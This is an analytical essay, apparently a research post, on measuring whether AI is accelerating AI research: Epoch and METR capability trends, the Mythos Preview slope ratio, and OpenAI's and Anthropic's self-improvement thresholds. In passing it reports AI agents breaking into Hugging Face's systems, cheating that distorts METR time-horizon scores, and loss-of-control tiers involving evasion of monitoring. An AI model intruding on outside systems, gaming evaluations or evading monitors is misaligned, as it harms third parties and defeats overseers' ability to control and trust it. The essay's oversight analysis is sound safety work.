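| 1 | 1.8 | 1.27 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.96 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.30 | 1.13 |

In the moderate case, a year's progress takes about nine months if the fourfold gain covers everything, and nearly eleven if it doesn't. Either is still a large effect for a company in a close race, but much smaller than a fourfold speedup in progress, which would cut the year to three months.

The results change with the assumed pace of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, one of the higher estimates, algorithms would make up about 60 percent of progress instead of 42 percent, and doubling their pace would speed up total progress by a factor of 1.6. The table's assumption that 30 percent more research output makes algorithmic progress 30 percent faster is generous. Whitfill and Wu include a penalty for many researchers working in parallel, since some of them will duplicate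 each other's work.

### Algorithms that pay off only in large runs

Splitting progress neatly into algorithms and compute may be a mistake. An earlier study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Most of the innovations saved less than half the compute. Together they made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

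The rest of the gain seems to depend on the size of the training run. Before 2017, language models commonly used networks called LSTMs, which transformers then replaced. To predict text as well as a modern transformer, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute in the smaller of two comparisons and 29 times as much in the larger. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the training runs of 2023 and estimated that the switch to transformers gave a gain of about 350-fold. A better way of dividing compute between the size of the network and the amount of text contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed only 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of it comes from the first two changes, whose value depends on the size of the run.

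This extrapolation is bold because the largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable weights), tiny compared with a current model, and a slightly different trend would change the result a lot. LSTMs might also have done better if people had tuned them for as many years as they have tuned transformers. The study stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training, and includes no experiments on training data.

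If the result is roughly right, some of what counts as algorithmic progress was the effect of larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger models that all use the same improved transformer design. The models' efficiency appears to rise by 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so there is no progress by that comparison.

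This reduces the gain for a lab whose researchers have become faster. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the study as finding algorithmic progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Suppose that, of the threefold yearly growth assumed above, only 1.5-fold would happen without larger runs. Doubling that part would speed up total progress by a factor of about 1.16 instead of 1.4. This is probably too pessimistic, because it leaves out researchers' contribution in finding the transformer.

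### Would a better model need fewer experiments?

All these calculations assume that AI lets people do the same kind of research faster. A better model might also improve the research itself, by choosing experiments that are more likely to work or by getting information from a small run that used to require a large one. The lab would then get more useful research done with each chip, and compute would limit progress less than the formulas imply.

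Whitfill and Wu's framework can be used to estimate the size of this effect. If a lab has enough research compute for one frontier-sized run, it can do one experiment at full size, or a thousand if runs a thousandth of that size are equally informative. Whitfill and Wu treat the ratio between the two sizes as constant. But if a better model can learn as much from runs half as large, the lab can do twice as many experiments with the same chips. With four times the labour and this doubling of experiments (K = 2), research output rises by a factor of 2.5 when labour and compute substitute poorly, compared with 1.43 without the doubling. When they substitute well, it rises by a factor of 2.7, compared with 1.96. Better choices would therefore matter more than the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate, and they would help most where compute is the tightest constraint.

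More efficient training methods don't have this effect by themselves. They make a given experiment cheaper, but they also let a lab train a better frontier model for the same money, and near-frontier experiments have to stay close to that model's level.

Researchers spend much of their time on ideas that fail, so there should be plenty of room for better choices. If one experiment in ten now leads to an improvement, a model that raised this to two in ten would help as much as doubling the number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues count Anthropic's test of research decisions as evidence for acceleration, although Anthropic chose moments for the test when the researcher had made a mistake.

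The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations and in METR's speedrun test often used their experiments poorly. But labs have since replaced the models behind those agents, so this is weak evidence about the newest models.

A more lasting difficulty follows from Gundlach and colleagues' result. If the most valuable ideas help mainly at large scale, small-scale tests will undervalue them and may even make some look harmful. A model with excellent judgement could perhaps predict which ideas will improve with scale, but it would have to learn this from large experiments, and labs can run few of those. So better judgement probably saves more compute on routine improvements than on finding an advance as important as the transformer.

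Labs could use their own records to check how far this goes. If models are choosing better experiments, labs should use less compute per improvement that makes it into the final run after each new model arrives, unless the remaining improvements are getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish how their spending on experiments changes over time, but it is still unclear to outsiders even what that spending consists of.

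## Looking for the contribution in the capability trend

If AI speeds up research, models should eventually improve faster. So one can measure how fast models improve, check whether the pace has risen, and ask how much of the rise is due to AI, rather than estimating how fast researchers work and predicting progress from that. The scores of finished models already reflect slow meetings, failed experiments and chip shortages, so nobody has to guess how much those matter. But the scores also reflect larger training runs, new staff and human ideas, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from AI.

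### The slope ratio

The method has four steps:

1. Give each model a capability score and plot it against the model's release date.
2. Choose a breakpoint, then fit one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it.
3. Divide the later slope by the earlier one.
4. Work out how much of any rise has causes other than AI.

The third step calculates how much progress has accelerated. Suppose a lab's models gained 15 points a year until last October and have gained 24 points a year since, which is 1.6 times as fast. If larger training runs explain three of the nine extra points a year and new human ideas explain another three, AI added the remaining three.

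Anyone with a list of scores can do the first three steps. The fourth requires knowledge of what happened inside the lab.

The ratio also assumes that a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. *General capability* compares the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily as large as the step from 115 to 130. The statistical model behind the index determines the spacing of the points, so a doubling in points per year is a doubling of progress only as that model measures it.

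### A break before coding agents

The public trend already contains one large acceleration. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, which is about 90 percent faster. Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

Epoch AI also tested whether acceleration described progress better than steady growth, by fitting several curves to past data and comparing how well each predicted data left out of the fit. On three of four measures (its index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), progress had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards.

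AI's help with research is unlikely to explain this break, which came ten months before the first preview of Claude Code. Even early-2025 tools slowed down the experienced developers in METR's trial. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, puts the gap between the break and any speedup from AI at 18 months or more, because he doubts, based on anecdotes, that AI sped up any lab researcher before Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex.

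The timing fits reasoning models much better. Labs train these models with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models without this training. Popst suspects that such an acceleration is temporary. Labs could increase their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly because they started from almost nothing, but they can't keep up that pace.

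Epoch describes the rise since September 2024 as linear, and its data up to September 2026 show no clear further acceleration. In November 2026, a chart by Globaia based on Epoch's data showed the frontier at 174, the score of Claude Fable 5.2. Growth of 14 points a year from OpenAI's o1, which scored about 143 in December 2024, would have put the frontier at between 169 and 170. The new score is four or five points above that trend, but it comes from a single model, and Epoch's scores can shift by a few points when it recalculates the index.

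### Mythos Preview and the cards that followed

Anthropic (2026) defines one threshold in its safety framework by a doubling of the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, so it has a reason to track this ratio. It uses its own version of Epoch's index, which METR calls AECI. AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, along with Epoch's public data. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable to Epoch's published scores.

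In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic split the capability trend at an earlier model and compared the slopes before and after it. The ratio of the slopes was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the data and methods used.

The range is so wide because the later line depended heavily on one new model. Anthropic has since reported that its frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6 improved by about 13.6 points a year, and that Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend. If the later line starts at a model that was exactly on the trend two months before Mythos Preview, the old pace would have added 2.3 points and the actual gain was 8.1, a ratio of 3.6. If it starts at a model on the trend five months before, the old pace would have added 5.7 points and the actual gain was 11.5, a ratio of 2.0.

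The score was also unusually uncertain, since most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. Epoch's index assumes an S-shaped relationship between capability and benchmark results, so a rise from 97 to 98 percent on a test implies about as large a gain in capability as a rise from 50 to 60 percent. A few faulty questions can therefore change a very strong model's score a lot. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a lab has to keep adding harder ones.

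Anthropic wrote that the driver it could identify for the rise came from "specific human research advances made without meaningful assistance from the models then available". Looking for the cause among specific changes is sensible, because a lab knows which changes went into a model and can often test how much each one helped. The weaker models of 2025 are also unlikely to have produced such a jump.

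But looking for identifiable advances probably underestimates AI's contribution. If a researcher has an idea and Claude writes the code for the fifty experiments that refine it, most people would call the result a human advance. Yet without Claude, the researcher might have run only ten of those experiments and found the improvement months later. Anthropic also didn't publish what the advances were, so outsiders can't judge how much AI helped with them.

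Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old line. It didn't change the slope ratio, because Mythos Preview was still the stronger model. The estimates in later cards were also above 1. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives at least 1.5 for the Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7 for the Haiku card. These estimates aren't independent confirmations, because each reuses most of the same models.

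### How soon a doubling becomes visible

If models have been improving by 15 points a year and the pace suddenly doubles, they gain an extra 3.75 points in three months and 7.5 in six. The error in the scores determines whether anyone can detect this. Epoch's 90 percent interval for o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, is about five points wide, which implies a standard error of about 1.5 points.

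A gain is the difference between two scores. If each score has an independent error of 1.5 points, the error of the gain is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points. After three months, the extra 3.75 points are about 1.8 times this error, just short of the usual threshold of about two. After six months, the extra 7.5 points are about 3.5 times the error, so the doubling is clear.

The table shows the range in which the measured ratio would fall 95 percent of the time, assuming the old slope is known exactly.

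| Time since the pace changed | Gain at the old pace | Measured ratio if the pace doubled | Measured ratio if it rose 1.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.75 points | 0.9 to 3.1 | 0.2 to 2.4 |
| 6 months | 7.5 points | 1.4 to 2.6 | 0.7 to 1.9 |
| 12 months | 15 points | 1.7 to 2.3 | 1.0 to 1.6 |

A fourfold gain in researchers' speed might accelerate capability progress by up to about 1.3 times. An acceleration that large takes about a year to detect, so six months without a visible one is weak evidence that AI isn't helping.

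Real trends are harder to read than this. Models scatter around the line even when their scores are accurate, because some are larger or more ambitious than others. The pace may also rise gradually, which Epoch AI lists as a limitation of its detection method because the method looks for a single breakpoint. If the pace climbed evenly from 15 to 30 points a year over twelve months, the acceleration would add only 1.9 points in the first six months and 7.5 over the full year. Someone who tries many breakpoints and reports the most striking one will also find accelerations due to chance.

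### METR's estimate for Anthropic

By October 2026 the data covered a longer period. METR spent eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal records, and its analysis included scores for models Anthropic had not released. Three of these finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR found that scores had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since, a ratio of 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

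With public models alone, thezvi notes, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The several stronger internal models that came after it make that argument much harder. They are also the main reason METR's ratio is higher than the one in the Haiku card.

The result still depends on METR's method, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different choices. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. The lower ratio could be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025, because a company's slope is temporarily steeper while it catches up. It could also be too low if competitors had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, which would have inflated scores in the baseline period.

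METR's overall judgement that the pace has doubled applies to well-specified tasks and is based partly on the redacted evidence. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiplier were 1.3 or 3.

Dates can also cause errors when a dataset contains unreleased models. Suppose a lab's models gain a steady 15 points a year, and an analyst dates the older models by their release but the newest by the end of its training, three months before its release. A gain that took twelve months then seems to have taken nine. The slope rises to 20 points a year, and the ratio of the new slope to the old is 1.33, even though the real rate of progress has not changed. Conversely, if a lab starts holding its models back for longer, progress looks slower to outsiders than it really is.

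### Ruling out compute

Larger training runs are the most obvious alternative explanation. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend line. If Anthropic's scale is similar to Epoch's, scores rise by 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase in training compute, so a run about 2.4 times as large as the trend would predict is enough to explain the gap. A single model above the trend is therefore poor evidence of faster research.

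A whole year at double the pace is much harder to explain this way. If training compute normally grows 4.5-fold a year, it would have to grow about 45-fold to add another 15 points. METR saw Anthropic's figures for training compute and says it is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration.

Some doubt remains because the later period is short. Globaia relays an argument from the publication Scheme that one bigger training run could explain much of the rise, leaving a real acceleration of only 1.2 to 1.5. METR's finding on compute is evidence against this.

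### How much of the rise is due to AI

With compute ruled out, the acceleration could still come from AI, human research, more staff or better data. METR guesses that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but calls this substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

If both of METR's central figures are right, AI was adding about 11 of the 14 extra points a year. At the old pace, Anthropic needed about nine months to gain that much. The 11 points are the combined effect of all the models Anthropic used, so they don't measure how much any one model contributed to its successor.

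The single break in October 2025 is in tension with METR's account of the causes. If human advances caused much of the rise at first and AI causes most of it now, either the human advances faded as AI's help grew or the pace has kept rising since the break. A straight line through a year of scores can't show which happened. METR warns that it may be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months.

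METR's attribution also relies on what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls and interviews, those who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

The calculation that turned a fourfold gain in labour into an acceleration of progress can also show whether such answers fit the trend. With the same inputs, a twelvefold gain speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24, 1.72 or 2.24, depending on whether people and chips substitute for each other poorly, moderately well or well. METR's figures imply that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8, close to the middle case. If staff overestimate their gain by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did, the middle case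 falls to 1.55.

So the two kinds of evidence are compatible, but the calculation would have fitted almost any ratio between 1.2 and 2.2. The evidence that the pace rose is considerably stronger than the evidence that AI caused most of the rise. Besides the index's focus on easily checked tasks, METR lists two reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration: it may give too little weight to human causes, and Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

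### The delay between help and results

A model's help appears in the capability trend only when a later model that benefited from it is scored. Researchers first have to use the earlier model for a while, then put their findings into a training run, wait for it to finish and test the result. If use takes three months, training three months and testing two, the delay until release is eight months.

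With an eight-month delay, help from the first version of Claude Code would have reached a released model in October 2025, the month in which METR places the break. But that version was much weaker than later ones. Help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, would have reached one around the end of May 2026, after Mythos Preview. If Popst is right about when AI began to speed up researchers, the delay supports Anthropic's claim that people were responsible for Mythos Preview.

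For the same reason, Opus 4.7's position near the old trend line is not evidence that Mythos Preview failed to speed up research. Opus 4.7 came too soon to have benefited much. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by March 2026, so the internal models that finished training that summer and autumn are among the first it could have helped substantially.

The delay also makes the trend a late warning. If help takes eight months to reach a released model, and the doubling then takes six months to stand out from the error in the scores, the lab will notice it about fourteen months after the help began. Scoring models internally as soon as they finish training saves perhaps two of those months.

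### Tracking algorithmic efficiency directly

A lab can get a signal before its next big model by measuring its algorithmic efficiency every few months, for example at a fixed level of accuracy in predicting text. This also removes the effect of larger training budgets.

Suppose efficiency normally triples each year. It would then rise by a factor of 1.32 in three months, or 1.73 if the pace of algorithmic progress doubled. A lab that can measure the required compute to within about 5 percent would see the difference clearly in that time. It can also repeat the measurement with many small training runs, whereas it produces only a few frontier models a year.

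Small runs can miss gains that appear only at large scale, which seem to have made up most of the progress between 2012 and 2023. A test of how well a model predicts text also misses improvements in reinforcement learning, so a lab needs a separate measure for those. Even a perfect efficiency figure would show only that methods were improving faster. To find out why, the lab would have to record what people and models each did for every change in its methods.

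In May, METR (2026) recommended that Anthropic report evidence that would give an earlier indication of AI progress. Cunningham, who works at METR, and colleagues count the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside labs among the biggest unknowns and think companies could publish measures of it. METR later saw Anthropic's historical efficiency data, but the public still doesn't have a growth rate from it. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, arguing that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. A yearly growth rate would reveal much less, and it would let outsiders check whether better methods can explain the rise in scores.

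## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, includes rules for what the company should do if its models start improving faster. The framework covers three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. They concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research. The first version included self-improvement in a broader category called model autonomy. OpenAI separated it because capabilities that grow too fast for anyone to keep track of are themselves a danger.

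### The two thresholds

OpenAI has two thresholds for self-improvement:

- High: the model helps as much as if everyone doing research at OpenAI had received "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.
- Critical: the model can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with "fully automated AI R&D". Either of two signs is enough. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a "generational model improvement", such as the step from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, kept up "sustainably for several months".

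OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time, so it seems to assume that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

A model that reaches High in self-improvement needs security controls that meet the High standard, such as protection of its weights. The framework lists no other safeguards specific to this level, whereas a model that is High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misuse and against its own misbehaviour. OpenAI sees High self-improvement mainly as the point by which it should have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at Critical. A High finding would change little today, because OpenAI's recent models already need the same standard of security for being High or above in biology and cybersecurity.

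At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified them.

The two thresholds are very far apart. If a good assistant doubles the labour available to each researcher, progress speeds up by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.15, using the earlier formula and weights for labour and experiment compute. To make progress five times as fast through better algorithms alone, a lab would need about 10.5 times the research output. That takes 44 times the labour if people and chips substitute well for each other, and about 350 times if they substitute moderately well. If they substitute poorly, no amount of labour is enough. On these assumptions, a lab where AI had doubled the pace of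 progress would be well past High but far short of the fivefold mark.

### What Critical has meant in practice

OpenAI has already applied the Critical rule in cybersecurity, where the requirement to halt is almost identical. On 7 August 2026 it determined that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused Astra work that didn't meet a stricter security standard but continued some training and testing that did. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. These measures were partly a response to a separate incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

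OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical finding on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning. A Critical finding therefore need not cause a long halt, because development has to stop only until OpenAI has safeguards that it considers good enough. These safeguards can still require a lot of compute. The company estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors.

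Self-improvement would probably be harder to manage than cyber risk. OpenAI could release Astra while limiting what outsiders can do with its cyber skills, but the danger in self-improvement comes from the company's own research. Slowing that research means giving up the speed that makes the model valuable to the lab.

OpenAI also said in its August statement that it would "evolve" the framework, and Free Press Journal reported that the rewrite was under way (*OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). No new version appears to have come out since. OpenAI was still judging new models against the High self-improvement threshold in late September, so the 2025 wording seems to remain in force.

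OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It treats self-improvement as one source of loss of control, a risk it divides into three tiers. A model in the second tier is broadly as good as an expert at complex, sustained tasks, and one in the third is better than the best experts at most complex projects. Both tiers also involve an ability to evade monitoring, but neither depends on how fast AI is progressing. When OpenAI (2026) published the document, it said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

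### The internal research tests

OpenAI runs automated tests on each major model before release. Every test has an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group can conclude without further study that the model hasn't reached High. It can also ask for a deeper study, and it is supposed to weigh all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

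Two of the earlier self-improvement tests used OpenAI's past work. In Monorepo-Bench, models tried to reproduce code changes that the company's engineers had made. In OPQA, they tried to diagnose problems that had delayed its research. Such tests are realistic and have answers that OpenAI already knows. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that models were approaching the maximum score on Monorepo-Bench, and that some OPQA problems were unsolvable under test conditions. Low OPQA scores in older system cards may therefore have made models look further from the High threshold than they were.

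Since GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI has used five tests:

- Internal Research Debugging: 41 tasks based on real bugs in OpenAI's experiments, which took experienced researchers hours to days to solve. In six tasks, the model has to discover misbehaviour by another model or a faulty training environment without a hint about what to look for.
- KernelGen 1P: writing faster kernels for OpenAI's own hardware.
- NanoGPT: shortening the training of a small language model on one chip. The score is the share of training time saved, and the best human solution saves 72.38 percent, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast.
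- PostTrainBench Lite: improving a small pretrained model on a given benchmark, with five hours and one chip. A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means matching the version that already has post-training.
- MLE-Bench Revised: 72 problems in the style of Kaggle's machine-learning competitions.

The debugging test is the closest to everyday research at OpenAI. Astra scored 78.05 percent, or 32 of the 41 tasks, which OpenAI places below its indicative threshold for High. The threshold must therefore be between 33 and 41 solved tasks. With so few tasks, chance alone could easily move a model's score by four or five tasks in either direction, so Astra may be closer to the threshold than its score indicates, or further away.

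An appendix to the same card puts Astra's debugging result below "the Critical threshold" instead of the High threshold. This is probably a mistake, but the difference matters because a model below Critical can still be High.

### The decisions so far

OpenAI doesn't appear to have classed any model as High in self-improvement. It found o3 and o4-mini, the first models it assessed under version 2, to be below High in all three categories. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) placed Sol, the strongest model in that family, and the cheaper Terra and Luna below High in self-improvement. OpenAI reached the same finding for updated versions of Sol and Luna in August, and for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September. The two GPT-6 models scored slightly lower than their predecessors on the debugging test.

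GPT-5.5 came out after o3 and o4-mini and before the GPT-5.6 family. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on an internal benchmark for self-improvement. Since Sol was still below the High threshold, GPT-5.5 was almost certainly below it too.

The article also describes Sol helping to make another model, Luna. From a short prompt, Sol found a training configuration, selected chips and ran Luna's post-training script, though Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later qualified this account. Running a script is a much smaller contribution than inventing the training method, and Luna is a weaker model than Sol. But Sol did work that engineers would otherwise have had to do, so its help could still have been useful despite OpenAI's finding below High.

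### A research intern below High

Three days after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that the agents needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

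If High required an AI that works like a mid-career engineer, the claim and the finding would be easy to reconcile. A good engineer can start from a vague description, notice when an approach is failing and try another. An employee who needed help with more than half of the day-long tasks they completed would not meet that standard. OpenAI's agents also reportedly complete only 35 percent of day-long tasks. If that figure includes tasks on which people helped, the agents complete fewer than 18 percent alone.

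But High depends on the model's impact, and a researcher can use many unreliable agents at once. Suppose a researcher gives agents 20 tasks a week, each of which would take a person six hours. If 35 percent succeed, those seven tasks save 42 hours of human work. If the researcher spends 20 minutes describing and checking each task, and steps in four times for half an hour each, that takes less than nine hours in total. The researcher gains about as much as a full-time assistant would provide. If everyone at OpenAI did this, and the tasks were worth doing, the impact could reach High even though most attempts fail.

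The intern claim is therefore compatible with a finding below High only if OpenAI's researchers get less out of their agents than this. That is quite possible, because many research tasks are hard to describe well enough for an agent, checking a failed attempt can take hours, and a human engineer remembers the project from one week to the next. But the hundredfold growth in the share of research compute spent on coding agents suggests that OpenAI finds them useful.

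The five tests can't settle this, because they measure what a model does by itself, while High is about how much it helps researchers. OpenAI could ask its researchers whether they would go back to the AI tools of 2024 in exchange for a full-time, mid-career engineer. If most of them refused, that would be evidence for High, regardless of the model's debugging score. The survey would have the usual weaknesses, but it would address how much the model helps researchers.

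OpenAI could also rate a model High as a precaution. It has done this in biology, where it treats Astra as High but acknowledges that further studies may change the conclusion. Doing the same for self-improvement would require little more of the company, since the required security is already supposed to be in place.

### Criticism of the fivefold trigger

Critics have mostly not objected to the High threshold. The 2025 paper *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged it "not too high", reasoning that models below it aren't frightening in this respect. The Critical threshold has drawn harsher criticism. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the trigger comes too late, that nobody can measure it and that OpenAI certifies itself.

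By the post's estimate, OpenAI could make about three years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before the lagging indicator required it to halt. If "several months" means six, six months at five times that pace produce as much progress as 30 months did before, and the rest comes from the speedup on the way to fivefold. With a twofold trigger, which the post attributes to Anthropic, six months would produce only 12 months' worth. On Epoch's capability index, 30 months of progress at 15 points a year is about 37 points, more than the rise from o1 to the strongest model of November 2026.

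OpenAI also doesn't define a generation or specify how to recognise equivalent progress. Even its example, the step from o1 to o3, is ambiguous. The o3 announcement came 14 weeks after the o1 preview in September 2024, but about 19 weeks passed between the full releases, so one fifth of the time could be just under three weeks or just under four. The 2024 baseline is even more ambiguous. Epoch's index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, so five times the 2024 pace could mean 40 points a year or 75.

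The lagging indicator should still be measurable, because a fivefold acceleration is large enough to show up quickly. If models normally gain 15 points a year on a benchmark, a month at five times that pace adds five extra points, more than twice the typical error in the difference between two scores. New benchmarks would have to keep up with the models, but detecting the change would not take years of data. The missing definitions would matter more if progress were three or four times as fast as normal, because OpenAI could then argue about whether it had reached the threshold.

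The post proposes instead to halt when METR's 50 percent time horizon passes two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. A number would be clearer than the present wording. If the horizon is now about a work week and doubles every 3.6 months, as The Information reported, it would reach two months of full-time work in a little under a year. But time horizons have become hard to measure too. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating. Two months of work is about 350 hours, so for a model only slightly better than Sol, the decision to halt could depend on how cheating is scored.

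An independent evaluator would still help. According to the post, the GPT-5.5 system card named outside evaluators for OpenAI's other two categories, but none for self-improvement. The Astra card continues this pattern, with outside tests by SecureBio in biology and Irregular in cybersecurity. In one partial exception, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and stated that it did not believe the model met the Critical threshold for self-improvement. This second opinion was useful, but it relied partly on scores OpenAI supplied and didn't address whether Sol was High. METR also had no power over the decision.

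*OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks voluntary frameworks could eventually need to become widely mandated standards, possibly with third-party auditors. Under the current framework, OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when it decides that a model warrants deeper testing and that involving them is feasible.

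Another weakness is a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor and conclude that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. The clause makes some sense for biological weapons, since refusing to help a terrorist achieves less if another company's model will help. It makes much less sense for self-improvement, because OpenAI's own research doesn't become any safer if a competitor loses control of its research.

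OpenAI doesn't seem to have publicly replied to the post, but the framework's text supports a good reply. The three-year calculation applies only to the lagging indicator, which OpenAI doesn't have to wait for. A superhuman research agent would be enough for a Critical finding as soon as OpenAI recognised it, before any acceleration had shown up in the models. The framework also calls for additional safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" Critical. With Astra, OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence 25 days before it confirmed the cyber finding. On this reading, the fivefold test is a backstop in case the earlier warnings fail.

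The strength of this defence depends on what causes the acceleration. If it came from one exceptionally capable agent, the leading indicator should be met first. But a very large number of merely competent agents could also supply the labour of 350 times as many researchers. Progress might then speed up greatly without any agent that OpenAI would call a superhuman scientist, leaving only the late trigger.

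The leading indicator also has no published test. In biology, by contrast, OpenAI has separate evaluations for High and Critical, each with an indicative threshold. The five self-improvement tests cover debugging, optimisation and small-scale training, and a model could do very well on all of them without being able to choose a good research question. OpenAI could strengthen the leading indicator by stating in advance which research problems an agent would have to handle better than its best scientists, and by letting someone outside the company judge the results.

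## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that Anthropic first published in September 2023, includes a threshold for AI research. Anthropic has rewritten this threshold several times since 2024, while OpenAI has apparently kept the same wording for its own since April 2025. By September 2026 Anthropic had not found that any model crossed Anthropic's threshold, but over that year it had become less sure that none had.

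### The 2024 and 2025 thresholds

The first version of the policy had a threshold for models that could replicate and adapt on their own. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint. Reaching it would prompt more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but would no longer automatically require those safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. It feared that such models would make AI improve faster than anyone could evaluate it, and thought they might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

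In March 2025 Anthropic split the new threshold into two levels, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept:

- AI R&D-4: the model can do the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for Anthropic.
- AI R&D-5: the model can cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning that effective compute grows as much in one year as it did in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

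Anthropic set the threshold for the second level at about 1,000-fold growth in one year, which is roughly two years' growth at the rate it had estimated. It estimated that the training compute of frontier models had grown 4.2-fold a year, and that better algorithms and better post-training contributed further factors of 2.8 and 3. Together these make about 35-fold growth a year, or 35² = 1,225-fold over two years, which Anthropic rounded down. The post-training factor was an informal estimate, and the threshold depends heavily on it. With a factor of 2 instead of 3, the threshold would have been about 550-fold.

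This test applied to the world's most capable model, whoever built it, and it counted larger training runs. Under a literal reading, a competitor could have triggered it by buying enough chips, without any help from AI.

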